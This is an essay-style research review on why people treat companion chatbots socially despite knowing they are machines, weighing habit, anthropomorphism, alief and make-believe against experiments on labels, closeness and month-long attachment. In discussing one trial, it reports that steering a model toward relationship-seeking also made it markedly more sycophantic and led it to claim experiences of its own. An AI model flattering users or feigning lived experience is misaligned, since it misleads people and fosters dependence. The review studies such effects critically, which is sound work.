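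An experiment could test indirectly whether the knowledge slips out of mind. Participants would talk to a chatbot for two hours, believing that the study was about conversation and reaction speed. Half would talk about something painful in their own lives and half about something absorbing but impersonal, such as planning a long journey. At a few random moments, a string of letters would appear, and they would press a key to say whether it was a real word. Some of the words would relate to machines, such as "software" or "robot", and others would be equally common words of the same length. People tend to recognise a word faster when a related idea is already active in their minds, so faster responses to the machine words would suggest that participants had the machine in mind.

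Absorption might slow every response, so the researchers would compare response times for the two kinds of word. A third group, talking to a real person and knowing it, would show how much of the difference comes just from sitting at a computer. The differences would be small and noisy, so the experiment would need many participants. In a simpler test, the chatbot could mention that it just made coffee, and the researchers would record whether anyone pauses or objects.

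If the erosion argument is right, the advantage for machine words should shrink over the two hours, faster in the painful conversations and most in the people who become least guarded. If people became less guarded while the advantage stayed the same, a lapse in attention would not explain the change.

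## Why people respond socially to something they know is a machine

Suppose Ruth's companion app forgets her sister's name for the third time, and she types, "You're useless." It replies that it is sorry and hates to let her down. Ruth feels guilty and apologises. If asked at that moment, she would say that the app is software and can't be hurt. The man in the Day study who stopped trolling the chatbot because he felt mean was in much the same position.

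There are at least four explanations of how Ruth's guilt might not follow from her beliefs about the app. She may be acting from social habit, or she may have a motive for seeing human traits in the app. She may be reacting automatically, in a way her beliefs don't control, or taking part in a kind of make-believe. In all four, she can still know she is talking to a machine, but the explanations differ over what should happen to her guilt as the months pass.

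### Social habit

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues developed the theory that "computers are social actors". In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers and behaved politely towards them. They called this behaviour mindless, meaning that a social cue, such as a question, triggers a well-practised social rule, which the person follows without considering whether it suits a machine. Nass and Moon argued that neither anthropomorphism nor a deliberate decision to respond socially could explain the results.

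The best-known evidence from Nass's team is a politeness experiment from 1994. People usually give a kinder answer to someone who asks "How did I do?" than to a third party who asks about that person. The team had a computer teach students some facts, test them and then praise its own teaching. Students who rated the tutor on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, while those who rated it on an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5. The program called itself "this computer", never "I", so it gave the students little encouragement to think of it as a person.

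Habit explains Ruth's apology well, because people apologise often and an expression of hurt is a strong cue to do it. It explains her guilt less well, because people can say "sorry" out of habit without feeling anything. If Ruth still feels bad after thinking about the app for ten minutes, she can hardly be responding mindlessly.

Byron Reeves and Nass went much further in their book *The Media Equation* (1996), claiming that "all people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media". They reasoned that human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, so experience with computers should make no difference. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports a test of this claim, which repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands. The original had only ten in each group. Both of Heyselaar's groups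 gave the tutor the same rating, 5.7. She suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new, as talking back and forth with a computer was in the early 1990s.

Heyselaar's result has another possible explanation. Ratings on the tutor's own computer hardly differed between the two experiments (5.6 and 5.7), but ratings on the other computer rose from 4.5 to 5.7. As she acknowledges, people now tend to assume that computers are connected, so her participants may have been polite on both machines. Or the tutor may have deserved 5.7, and the original difference may have been a fluke of a very small sample.

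Neither reading settles much about companion apps. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that the effect should still hold for chatbots, because they are newer than desktop computers and give richer social cues. Still, Heyselaar's result is a serious problem for the claim that everyone responds this way to every machine. People's replies to robots that greet them also vary more than an automatic response should. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, cite studies in which 97% of children and teenagers returned a robot's greeting in a laboratory, 78% of people did so in the lobby of a Danish concert hall, and only 40% replied to a talking wheelchair.

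### Motives for seeing a person

In 2007, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed a theory of anthropomorphism to explain this kind of variation. They suggested that people are more likely to see human traits in something when their knowledge of humans comes easily to mind and seems to apply, they want to understand and deal with the thing effectively, and they lack human company. Ruth meets all three conditions, since her companion writes in the first person, she often can't predict what it will say, and she lives alone.

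Some experimental evidence supports the role of loneliness. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes a study in which lonelier people were more likely to assign human traits to Clocky, a wheeled alarm clock that rolls away so that its owner has to get up to turn it off. In follow-up experiments, the researchers used films and other cues to make some people feel lonely, and those people more readily saw sympathy and considerateness in animals. This suggests that loneliness is a cause of anthropomorphism and not just correlated with it.

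A chatbot's manner also affects how people see it. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports an experiment by Alessia Telari and colleagues in which 163 people in Italy chatted with a chatbot for eight minutes. Those who chatted with a warm, empathetic version saw it as more capable of emotion than those who chatted with a factual one.

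On this account, Ruth feels guilty because she partly believes that the app has feelings to hurt. That explains the guilt directly, but it also means that her confident answer about software wasn't the whole truth. Like many of the Replika users in Manoli and colleagues' survey, she would know what the app is but be unsure whether it has an inner life. It is hard to tell how much people mean by such attributions. Someone can easily tick a box saying that an alarm clock has intentions, and may still feel no guilt about breaking it.

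### Alief

The philosopher Tamar Gendler (2008) discussed people who step onto a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon. They believe the glass will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, yet they tremble and want to get off. Gendler coined the word *alief* for the state that makes them tremble. An alief is an automatic bundle of an impression, a feeling and an urge to act. On the walkway, it combines the impression of a long drop, fear and an urge to retreat. An alief can persist even when the person knows it is out of place, whereas beliefs are supposed to change with the evidence.

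Ruth's guilt fits this pattern. The words "I hate to let you down" give her the impression that somebody is hurt, and she feels a pang and an urge to make amends, though she still believes nobody is there. De Santis and Rizzi similarly compare chatbot users to the audience at a magic show, who know there is a trick and are enchanted anyway.

Alief is better suited than habit to explaining a feeling that survives reflection, but it may name the conflict more than explain it. Without an independent measure, such as Ruth's heart rate when she reads the reply, a psychologist can infer that she has the alief only from the guilt it is supposed to explain. The idea also doesn't explain why the same reply gives one user a pang and makes another laugh.

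### Make-believe

In *Fearing Fictions* (1978), the philosopher Kendall Walton described Charles, a man watching a horror film about a deadly green slime. When the slime seems to come straight at him, Charles shrieks and grips his chair, but he doesn't run out of the cinema or warn anybody. Walton argued that Charles isn't literally afraid of the slime but is playing a game of make-believe in which it threatens him, and that his racing heart is part of the game.

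Clark and Fischer apply this tradition to social robots, which they regard as depictions, like puppets and ventriloquists' dummies. A depiction has three levels. Michelangelo's *David* is a block of marble, the marble is a statue of a man, and the statue helps viewers imagine the biblical David about to fight Goliath. Viewers can talk about any of these without confusion. Clark and Fischer also count voice assistants such as Siri as depictions. A companion app has the same three levels, since a program produces text, the text represents somebody speaking, and Ruth imagines the character who speaks.

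Clark and Fischer distinguish two things people do with a depiction, such as a social robot. They *engage* with it when they become absorbed in the imagined scene, and they *appreciate* it when they understand how the depiction produces that scene. People can do both almost at once. In one recorded scene, an English-speaking robot served water to three Danes and said "Cheers!" One woman raised her glass and said "Cheers" back. A moment later, still smiling at the robot, she talked to her friends in Danish, which would have been very rude if the robot had been an English-speaking guest. Clark and Fischer also describe an online forum for owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. These owners could be fond of Aibo while keeping in mind that it was a machine. One considered it part of the family, yet 75% of the forum's posts included words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer".

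On this view, Ruth's guilt is about the character. Film audiences seldom feel guilty because they can't do anything to the people on the screen, but a chatbot user can affect the character. Ruth's insult was a real act, even though the character is imaginary. A video game player may feel bad about betraying a friendly character for the same reason.

Some of the evidence for make-believe is weaker than it looks. Clark and Fischer cite a study in which 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said that Robovie had feelings, and 89% said that a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer infer that the children were thinking of the character when they answered the question about feelings and of the machine when they answered the one about selling. But people can give both answers without pretending. Most would say that a dog has feelings and that its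 owner can sell it.

In a published reply, Eng, Chi and Gray object that people stop treating robots as depictions once they meet one. They say that visitors to a haunted house know the werewolf is an actor, but that this knowledge matters very little when the werewolf chases them down a dark corridor. They also cite an experiment in which researchers told people to switch off a robotic cat and explained that this would wipe its memories and personality. When the cat pleaded for its life, people bargained with it, and one said, "I really have to do it now, I'm sorry!"

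Both examples can be read in other ways. The haunted house visitors scream but don't call the police, which is how Walton's Charles behaves. Someone playing along with the cat might apologise to it in the same words. But the haunted house exposes a weakness in the make-believe account, because nobody chooses to scream. In another reply, Doyle and Hodges suggest that cues in the situation can make people see the robot as a machine, a depiction or a character. If so, Ruth may take the character seriously without having decided to play.

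### What should happen to the guilt after a year

If Reeves and Nass were right that experience makes no difference, Ruth should feel as guilty about an insult after a year as she did in her first week. Her guilt should fade as chatbots become ordinary if Heyselaar is right about novelty. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) summarises a newer version of the habit theory, in which experienced users gradually develop separate social rules for machines and stop borrowing the ones they use with people. Ruth might then learn that she doesn't need to apologise to an app, or she might develop her own etiquette for it that is just as strict.

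In Epley and colleagues' theory, a user's motive for seeing a person in her companion app depends on her life outside it. The motive should weaken if the companion relieves her loneliness or she finds a circle of friends, and grow stronger if she stops spending time with people because she has the companion. De Santis and Rizzi link the impression of a mind to users' astonishment at what the software can do, so the impression would fade as they get used to it.

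An alief should change with practice rather than argument. Someone who cleans the glass walkway every day presumably stops trembling, and a user who insults a chatbot every day without consequence may stop feeling the pang. But Ruth comforts the companion, thanks it and says goodnight every night, which could make her response stronger. If she is instead playing make-believe, her response needn't fade, since viewers can follow the same soap opera for decades, but it could end in an evening if she lost interest.

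Reminding Ruth that she is talking to a machine would help tell these explanations apart. If her response is mindless, the reminder should interrupt it by making her think about the machine. If the response comes from an alief, which persists despite what she believes, the reminder should have little effect. If she is playing a game of make-believe, she would learn nothing new from it, because she already understood that she was talking to a machine.

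Of the four explanations, mindless habit fits best with the idea that people behave socially because they aren't thinking about the fact that they are talking to a machine. But if habit is the cause, the social response begins with the first exchange, before a long conversation could weaken their awareness that they are talking to a machine, which is a difficulty for the erosion argument.

### The same words under two labels

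The erosion argument also assumes that knowing you are talking to a machine limits closeness. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* by showing people the same answers under different labels. This was one of two randomised studies, which together involved 492 students aged 18 to 35, recruited in Germany.

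Participants spent 15 minutes on a written version of the Fast Friends Procedure, a set of increasingly personal questions that psychologists use to make strangers feel close quickly. After three warm-up questions about name, home and subject of study, they answered eight more, which were small talk for some participants and deep questions for others, such as their most treasured memory or what they valued most in a friendship. After each answer they read their partner's answer to the same question.

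Participants received answers prepared in advance. The researchers had collected the human answers from students in a laboratory and used those of three men and three women. For the AI answers, they asked PaLM 2, a Google language model, to invent six students and reply as each of them. Participants sat in a virtual waiting room while the software supposedly found them a partner, and random pauses made the exchange seem live.

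Participants rated their closeness before and after the main questions by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, with more overlap in each successive picture.

In the first study, all 322 participants believed that their partner was human. After deep questions, those who had read the AI's answers felt closer to their partner (4.48 on the nine-point scale) than those who had read human answers (3.85). After small talk, the difference was not statistically significant. The AI's characters had used more words about themselves, their emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who did so. But only six human and six AI partners answered the deep questions, so these results may partly reflect which students happened to supply the human answers.

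To test the effect of the label, the second study combined the deep-talk participants from the first study with 170 new ones, whom the researchers told that their partner was an AI. Half of the new participants read the AI's answers, and the rest read human answers falsely labeled as the AI's. Participants who believed their partner was an AI felt less close afterwards (3.72) than those who believed it was human (4.17). The difference of 0.45 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the label accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in closeness (partial eta squared 0.015, p = 0.028).

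Closeness still grew by 1.03 points over the conversation under the AI label, compared with 1.21 under the human label. Subtracting these gains from the final scores shows that the groups were about 0.27 points apart before the first deep question. So more than half of the label's apparent effect was present when participants knew little about their partner beyond a name, age, town and degree subject.

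People also wrote less to a supposed AI, averaging 182 words against 198 (partial eta squared 0.016), although what they wrote was just as personal. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that the AI label made people less motivated to take part, which reduced their closeness. Longer answers were associated with greater closeness, but lower closeness may have caused the shorter answers, since people tend to write less to somebody they feel less close to.

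The paper's full title says that the AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. The reported averages imply that AI and human answers both produced a closeness of about 3.7 under the AI label, so the AI's advantage did seem to disappear. But the test of whether the label changed that advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.155).

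These results count against the strongest version of the habit theory, in which words alone trigger a social response, whatever people believe about their source. They are weaker evidence against the other explanations. Participants in the AI group read answers from a supposed 25-year-old student with a home town and treasured memories. Some participants may have grown close to this character as readers do to a character in a novel, and some may have felt less close because they knew an AI couldn't have had the childhood it described.

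### Labels on empathy

Other experiments have tested how labelling replies as human or AI affects people's views of replies to their troubles. Kleinert and colleagues cite a study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) in which people preferred an AI's replies to a description of an emotional situation over human ones, but the preference reversed when they realised that an AI had written them. Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with more than 6,000 people in which AI wrote all the empathic replies and only the label varied. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care.

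Advice about how to word a letter to Ruth's sister is equally useful whether a person or a machine writes it, but "I feel for you" is valuable largely because somebody means it. Labeling a message as machine-written may therefore reduce the comfort people take from being cared about more than the comfort they take from putting a problem into words or being asked a good question.

A chatbot's behavior can still strongly affect how close people feel to it when they know it is a chatbot. In a second experiment by Telari and colleagues, which Dolan also describes, 158 people answered either superficial or personal questions from a chatbot. The chatbot's warmth was the main influence on closeness. Personal questions helped only indirectly. They led people to disclose more, which gave the chatbot more to respond to, and people felt closer when it responded supportively. In Kleinert and colleagues'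 study, the partner couldn't respond to what participants said because a person or a machine had written all its answers in advance. A companion app replies to what Ruth has just told it, which could make her feel much closer to it than those participants felt to their partner, whether or not the app is labeled as a machine.

### The first quarter of an hour

Knowing that the partner is an AI reduces closeness only slightly in a first conversation. The AI label lowered closeness by less than half a point, while eight questions and answers raised it by about a full point, even among people who believed they were talking to an AI. If those people had forgotten the label halfway through, their closeness would have been expected to rise by at most another half point. Forgetting could explain a strong attachment only if the knowledge held people back far more later in the relationship than it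 does at the beginning.

It may matter little that a companion is software while two strangers are swapping memories, but it may matter a great deal when one of them wants somebody to come to the hospital. Kleinert and colleagues also studied healthy students, excluding anyone with mental health difficulties, and these participants may have needed a companion less than Ruth does.

The study also can't show whether the label's effect wears off. The gap between the groups was no smaller 15 minutes after the first rating, which is little evidence about an evening of conversation and none about a year. The researchers didn't measure whether participants were still thinking about the label by the eighth question. An effect could persist because people remember the label, or because it lowered their expectations at the start and they never revised them.

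A proper test would randomly assign people to believe they were writing to a person or to an AI, give both groups the same kind of replies for several months, and measure closeness every week. If awareness of the machine fades, the AI group should gradually come to feel as close to their partner as the other group does. But researchers would have to let half of the participants grow attached to a person who didn't exist, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve that. In studies that last for weeks, researchers therefore usually tell everyone that the partner is an AI, so they can measure how closeness changes but not how much closer the same people would have felt to a human.

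## What changes over weeks of conversation

If long, emotional conversation makes people less reserved towards a machine, people who talk to an AI for weeks should grow more attached to it, and those who talk about their own lives should change most. The closest test is a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults in spring 2025 for short weekday conversations, and 1,820 of them reached the final session.

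The researchers randomly assigned people to emotional topics, such as health, careers and relationships, or to policy debates. They also randomized whether the AI remembered earlier conversations and how hard it tried to form a relationship. A *relationship-seeking* AI jokes, expresses emotion, claims experiences of its own and takes a personal interest in the user. A relationship-avoiding one is cold and formal.

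Another 1,506 people had a single session with the AI and answered further questions about a month later. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to them. People who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from people who agree to one, so comparisons within the four-week trial are more reliable than comparisons between the groups.

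### How the researchers made an AI warmer or colder

To make a chatbot warm, Kirk and colleagues changed the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model made by Meta. Instructing the model to be warm would have been simpler, but a participant could have undone that by telling it to "act more like a tool". The model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer turns it into long lists of numbers.

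The researchers had language models write thousands of example conversations, each with a warm reply and a cold reply to the same message. They then searched for a list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, that would make the warm replies more likely when added to the output of the model's 31st layer and the cold replies more likely when subtracted from it. To control the strength of the effect, they multiplied the vector by a number, λ, before adding it. Each participant talked to a model with a λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers estimated that the median AI model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their model with a λ of 0.28.

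Steering was hard to undo by asking the AI to change. In simulated conversations, the user asked the AI halfway through to change its manner. Models following written instructions then shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a separate test with 297 people, a higher λ made the AI seem steadily more relationship-seeking without making it less coherent.

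Steering the model toward relationship-seeking also raised its score on tests of sycophancy, from 36.9% at a λ of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but the warmer AI was probably also more agreeable. Some of the attachment that Kirk and colleagues attribute to relationship-seeking may therefore be a response to flattery.

### Sadder to stop, yet feeling less understood

Participants rated the AI after every conversation, and every Friday they answered questions about their attachment to it. The researchers measured separation distress by asking how far participants agreed with one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." They measured perceived understanding by combining three ratings: how connected people felt to the AI, how aware it seemed of their thoughts and feelings, and how well it understood them. All the ratings below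 are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Relationship-seeking AI compared with relationship-avoiding AI | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | 6.0 points higher | Rose 1.92 points a week |
| Perceived understanding | 10.3 points higher | Fell 1.70 points a week |
| More like a friend than a tool | 14.5 points higher | No significant change after week one |
| Engaging | 7.4 points higher | Difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
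| Helpful | No significant difference | Difference stayed about the same |

With each session, people rated the relationship-seeking AI 0.17 points less engaging and the cold AI 0.19 points more engaging. Yet sadness about stopping rose in every group, and it rose faster the more relationship-seeking the AI was.

Most of this rise came in the final week. On the first three Fridays, participants knew they would talk to the AI again on Monday, but on the fourth the conversations were over, so agreeing with the same statement meant something different. They were also about to lose a paid daily task, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study. These points don't explain why the relationship-seeking AI produced a steeper rise, since everyone faced the same ending. But the average increase of 1.92 points a week is better read as a reaction to the conversations ending than as a bond that deepened steadily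 over the month.

Kirk and colleagues explain the pattern with a distinction from addiction research between *liking* an experience and *wanting* more of it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can enjoy cigarettes less each year and want them more, while still knowing what a cigarette is.

The researchers also looked for this separation in individuals and classified 23.0% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, which they call a signal of dependency. In another 45.2%, liking and wanting rose together. They estimate that for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking AI, one more would show the dependency pattern than if they had debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one. "Dependency" is too strong a word here, because the researchers sorted people by whether each trend went up or down. Someone whose sadness rose by a point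 and whose liking fell by a point would count.

### Is forgetting the cause?

If Ruth forgot a little more each week that she was talking to a machine, she should feel both better understood by her companion and sadder to leave it. People in the trial felt sadder to leave but less understood, which is hard to explain by forgetting alone. On average, they rated the AI closer to a "tool" than a "friend", and these ratings had settled by the first Friday, after five conversations. Gradual forgetting should also have raised sadness gradually, but sadness rose mainly when people were about to lose the AI.

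These mismatches don't refute the idea that people forget, because Kirk and colleagues did not ask participants whether they were talking to a machine or test whether they had that fact in mind. Awareness might have faded while boredom lowered the ratings more than the fading raised them. The Friday questions also referred to "the AI", which would have reminded anyone who had stopped thinking about the fact that they were talking to a machine.

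The better evidence for erosion comes from two measures on which the gap widened between people who discussed emotional topics and people who debated policy. After the first week, the emotional-topics group was 4.15 points more comfortable sharing personal thoughts with the AI. By the fourth week, that gap was 9.26 points. The gap in reliance grew from 7.21 points to 10.06.

The topics could have produced much of this. One of the two reliance questions asked whether people had acted on the AI's advice or used its information that week. Someone who talks about sleeping badly can try the advice that night, but someone who debates tax policy may have nothing to act on until the next election. The policy group also had little reason to practise confiding. The AI always argued for the proposal under debate, so people in that group who disagreed with the proposal faced an opponent, while the emotional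 group had a listener. Comfort may not have risen in the emotional group at all, because the gap would also widen if comfort fell in the policy group.

Kirk and colleagues report that emotional topics raised reliance, comfort in sharing and perceived understanding, but they do not list separation distress among these effects. Separation distress rose over the month, yet emotional conversation is not known to have affected it. This makes it harder to argue that emotional talk causes the harm.

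Attachment peaked at a λ of 0.5 and was lower at 1, where the AI was warmest and most humanlike. If humanlike behaviour worked by making people forget they were talking to a machine, attachment should have been highest at 1. The researchers suggest that people recoil when an AI's displays of emotion or claims of lived experience go beyond what they expect of something that isn't human. Day's claim to have made coffee jarred on some of its users in the same way. An AI that goes too far in imitating a person may remind people that it is a machine, which would mean they hadn't lost that knowledge.

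Giving the AI a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to how participants saw it. They noticed when it could remember, rating its memory at 83.6 when it had one and 33.0 when it didn't. But memory moved their view of the AI only about three points towards "friend" and had no effect on how likeable or engaging they found it.

### Goodbyes and beliefs about consciousness

People's ratings may not match what they do, so Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. When participants had finished everything else, the researchers told them that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or end the study at once. The pay was fixed, so anyone who stayed to say goodbye spent extra time for no extra money.

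After a month, about 44% of participants said goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left without saying goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, so the single-session figure would be a little under 30%. Politeness to computers may explain much of that lower figure, but it's less clear why politeness would increase over time. The extra goodbyes could reflect attachment, or just a feeling that people should say goodbye after a month of talking. People who volunteer for a month-long study could also be more likely to say goodbye in the first place.

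People didn't always say goodbye out of fondness. They were also unusually ready to say goodbye to the coldest AI, and 15.8% of them felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. Some may have hoped it would finally say something kind.

The wording of the choice matters more to the erosion argument than the exact percentage. The researchers mentioned servers just before participants decided whether to say goodbye, which was probably one of the month's strongest reminders that they were talking to a machine. Nearly half still said goodbye to it. For these people at least, having the machine in mind didn't prevent them from taking the time to make a social gesture.

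Four weeks of conversation also changed what people believed about AI in general. At the end, the researchers asked how conscious AI assistants seem during a conversation and, separately, whether they really are conscious and can feel emotions, pain or pleasure. People who had talked to a relationship-seeking AI rated AI assistants 11.01 points higher on seeming conscious and 4.93 points higher on really being conscious than people who had talked to a relationship-avoiding one. Most participants still believed that AI isn't truly conscious.

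Kirk and colleagues found no such effect on belief after a single session (0.88 points, not statistically significant) and concluded that people need repeated conversations before they generalise from one AI to all of them. But the single-session group answered these questions a month after their only conversation, while the others answered on their last day. A single session might have shifted beliefs temporarily, with the effect wearing off before the questions were asked.

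This could weaken the restraint that knowing it is a machine is supposed to provide, even if the knowledge itself remains. Ruth may hold back from her companion because she thinks nobody is there. If a month of warm conversation makes her less sure of that, she may have less reason to hold back while still calling it a machine. This is more plausible than forgetting, and the trial gives it some support, though an average shift of five points is small.

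### What people do when the study ends

People who had talked to the relationship-seeking AI rated themselves 5.83 points out of 100 more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Discussing emotional topics raised the same intention by 7.50 points. People may not act on their stated intentions, however. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, followed people up to find out whether they kept using the chatbot.

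Researchers randomly assigned 183 Americans recruited online either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent in timestamped screenshots as proof, and 155 finished. In a follow-up survey four weeks later, 14 of 65 respondents in the Replika group (22%) had kept using it after the study, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group (62%) who had kept playing. Six people were still talking to Replika when they answered, and 26 were still playing word games.

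This doesn't necessarily contradict the UK result, because the two studies made different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues compared a warm AI with a cold one, while Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika with a crossword. A warm AI can create more demand than a cold one and still hold people's interest less well than a crossword. Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying, a sensible precaution that made intimacy harder.

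Guingrich and Graziano describe an earlier study by Croes and Antheunis (2021), in which 118 people had seven five-minute conversations over three weeks with Mitsuku, a chatbot that chose its replies by matching the user's words to rules written by people. Over the three weeks, participants' social attraction to Mitsuku fell, and they disclosed less to it. By the end, they did not regard it as a friend.

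People probably cooled on Mitsuku partly because it is an older program that matches patterns. Such a program soon repeats itself and loses track of the conversation, and users learn its patterns after a few conversations. Guingrich and Graziano also summarise a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues (2025), who asked 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Gemini or another modern chatbot for ten minutes a day about social and emotional matters. Their attachment to the chatbot rose, but their dependence on it didn't. The quality of the replies might explain why this group grew attached while the Mitsuku group cooled. The instructions might also explain it, since Chandra and colleagues told people to talk about their struggles, while the people in the Mitsuku study only had to get acquainted with the chatbot. A difference between chosen and assigned use can't explain it, because the researchers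 assigned the conversations in both studies.

Novelty wears off with old and new systems alike. The relationship-seeking AI in the UK trial lost much of its early advantage, just as Mitsuku lost its appeal. The findings also appear to conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Social attraction is close to liking, which tends to fade, while sadness at parting is closer to wanting. Croes and Antheunis's results, as Guingrich and Graziano report them, don't include a measure of wanting.

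Ruth differs from nearly all these participants because nobody paid her to start. People who choose a companion app want something from it, and those who find it tedious delete it, so long-term users are the people it suited. Harvard D3, an institute for research on digital technology, reports a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. Skjuve and colleagues (2022), whose work Guingrich and Graziano also describe, spent 12 weeks interviewing people who had recently chosen to start using Replika, and these users described relationships that formed gradually, much as friendships do. Interviews with willing users overstate how attached the average person would become, though trials that assign people to a chatbot probably understate the attachment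 of those who seek one out.

### What people bring to a new chatbot

In the Replika trial, what people wanted before they met the chatbot partly predicted how far they saw a mind in it. On the first day, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants how much they wanted company, support or somebody to talk to. Those who wanted it more later attributed more humanlike qualities to Replika, such as consciousness and the capacity to feel love or pain. The correlation was 0.34 after one week, 0.45 after two and 0.38 after three. Loneliness on the first day had almost no correlation with these attributions (0.03 on average), which is a problem for theories in which loneliness itself leads people to see human traits in things.

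Guingrich and Graziano measured anthropomorphism three times, but they report these correlations rather than whether the average rose or fell. Their study therefore shows who saw a mind in Replika, but not whether people saw more of one as the weeks passed. The word-game group's answers are another reason to read the ratings cautiously. When the researchers asked whether word games could feel fear or were conscious of themselves, some people in this group rated Wordle and similar games as somewhat humanlike. As with the alarm clock, it is hard to tell how seriously they meant it.

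Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, studied what happens when people who already have an AI companion meet a new chatbot. They first surveyed 303 American users of Replika or Character.AI about their own companions. Then 110 of them talked once a week for four weeks to "Study Bot", which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The bot had only a short instruction to act as an AI companion that listens and responds, and a record of earlier sessions, with no face or personality. After each conversation, participants rated the bot on the same 22 measures they had used for their own companions.

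Participants' first ratings of Study Bot were already close to those of their own companions on most measures, and people who rated their own companion highly tended to rate Study Bot highly too. Study Bot compared less favorably in the second week, when the gap widened on 16 of the 22 measures. The gap began to narrow in the third week.

Hwang and colleagues say in their summary that views of Study Bot had "significantly converged" on views of people's own companions by week three. Their detailed results support a weaker claim. The ratings changed direction in week three, but for most measures the researchers projected a full match only after the study's end, by extending a curve fitted to four weeks of data. The curve was a parabola, which always changes direction somewhere. The sample had also shrunk from 110 people to 84 by the last week, and people who found Study Bot dull were presumably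 among the most likely to leave.

On a seven-point scale, participants were less attached to Study Bot than to their own companion by 0.30 points in the first week, 0.79 in the second, and 0.24 in the fourth, when the difference was no longer statistically significant. They also rated Study Bot as less able to feel, for instance, pain or joy, by 0.77 points in the first week and 0.90 in the fourth. If people grew attached by coming to believe that the chatbot could feel, this second gap should have narrowed along with the attachment gap after the second week.

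The quick start is also a problem for the erosion argument. After one session with an unfamiliar chatbot, too little time for erosion, participants already responded to it much as they did to a companion they had used for months. Using their old companions may have worn down their reserve long before, and the effect may have carried over to the new chatbot. Equally, they may never have had much reserve towards machines, which would explain why they took up companion apps.

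Comparing people only before and after would have missed both the second-week dip in this study and the last-week jump in the UK trial, yet that is the usual method. *only time will tell* (Pi, 2026) describes a review by Pi and Rosco Hunter of 17 studies of AI companionship over time. Most are presented as longitudinal, but none defines the word, and few track how people change during the study.

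### What an attachment score leaves open

Psychologists who study bonds between people set a demanding standard for attachment, and *Human-AI attachment* describes the classic version. An attachment figure is a *safe haven*, to whom a person turns for comfort when distressed, and a *secure base*, whose support gives the person confidence to explore. The person also seeks to be near the figure and is distressed by separation. Kirk and colleagues' main measure covers separation distress with one question about sadness, and their reliance questions touch on turning to the AI for comfort. The trial did not require participants to show that the AI gave them confidence to explore.

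Researchers also use the word for different things. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 papers on reliance, attachment, companionship and dependence, and concluded that these labels refer to different processes. Of the 22 papers that reported new data, Yan rated 16 as weaker evidence and six as moderate. Yan selected and rated the papers alone, so another reviewer might have rated them differently. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a review of research on "problematic" AI use, finds six studies of psychological and emotional dependence. One of them applies a theory of love to people's interactions with ChatGPT, and another treats dependence partly as a behavioural addiction.

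The choice of framework can make a fond user look like an addict. To measure signs of dependence, Hwang and colleagues adapted questions from a Facebook addiction scale, such as whether people could imagine becoming restless if somebody stopped them from using their companion. But people might say the same about a daily walk without being addicted to it. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* warns against calling heavy or habitual chatbot use an addiction without convincing evidence of harm and of impaired control. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* separates three things that are easily confused: seeing a companion as humanlike, finding the conversations satisfying, and relying on it in a way the user can't regulate.

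Suppose Ruth's app closes down. If she is sad for a fortnight and then returns to her evening class, she was attached to it and has reacted normally to a loss. If months later she still can't sleep and has stopped going to work, something has gone wrong that a high attachment score would not have revealed. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, proposes the term *AI attachment dysregulation* for this persistent difficulty in adapting when a particular AI relationship changes or ends. It presents the idea as a hypothesis to test, not an established syndrome.

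An attachment score is no better a test of what Ruth believes. The editorial describes a 15-item scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 people. The scale covers emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. Ruth could score high on all three and still call her companion a machine every time she was asked.

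## Knowing it is a machine and knowing what it is trying to do

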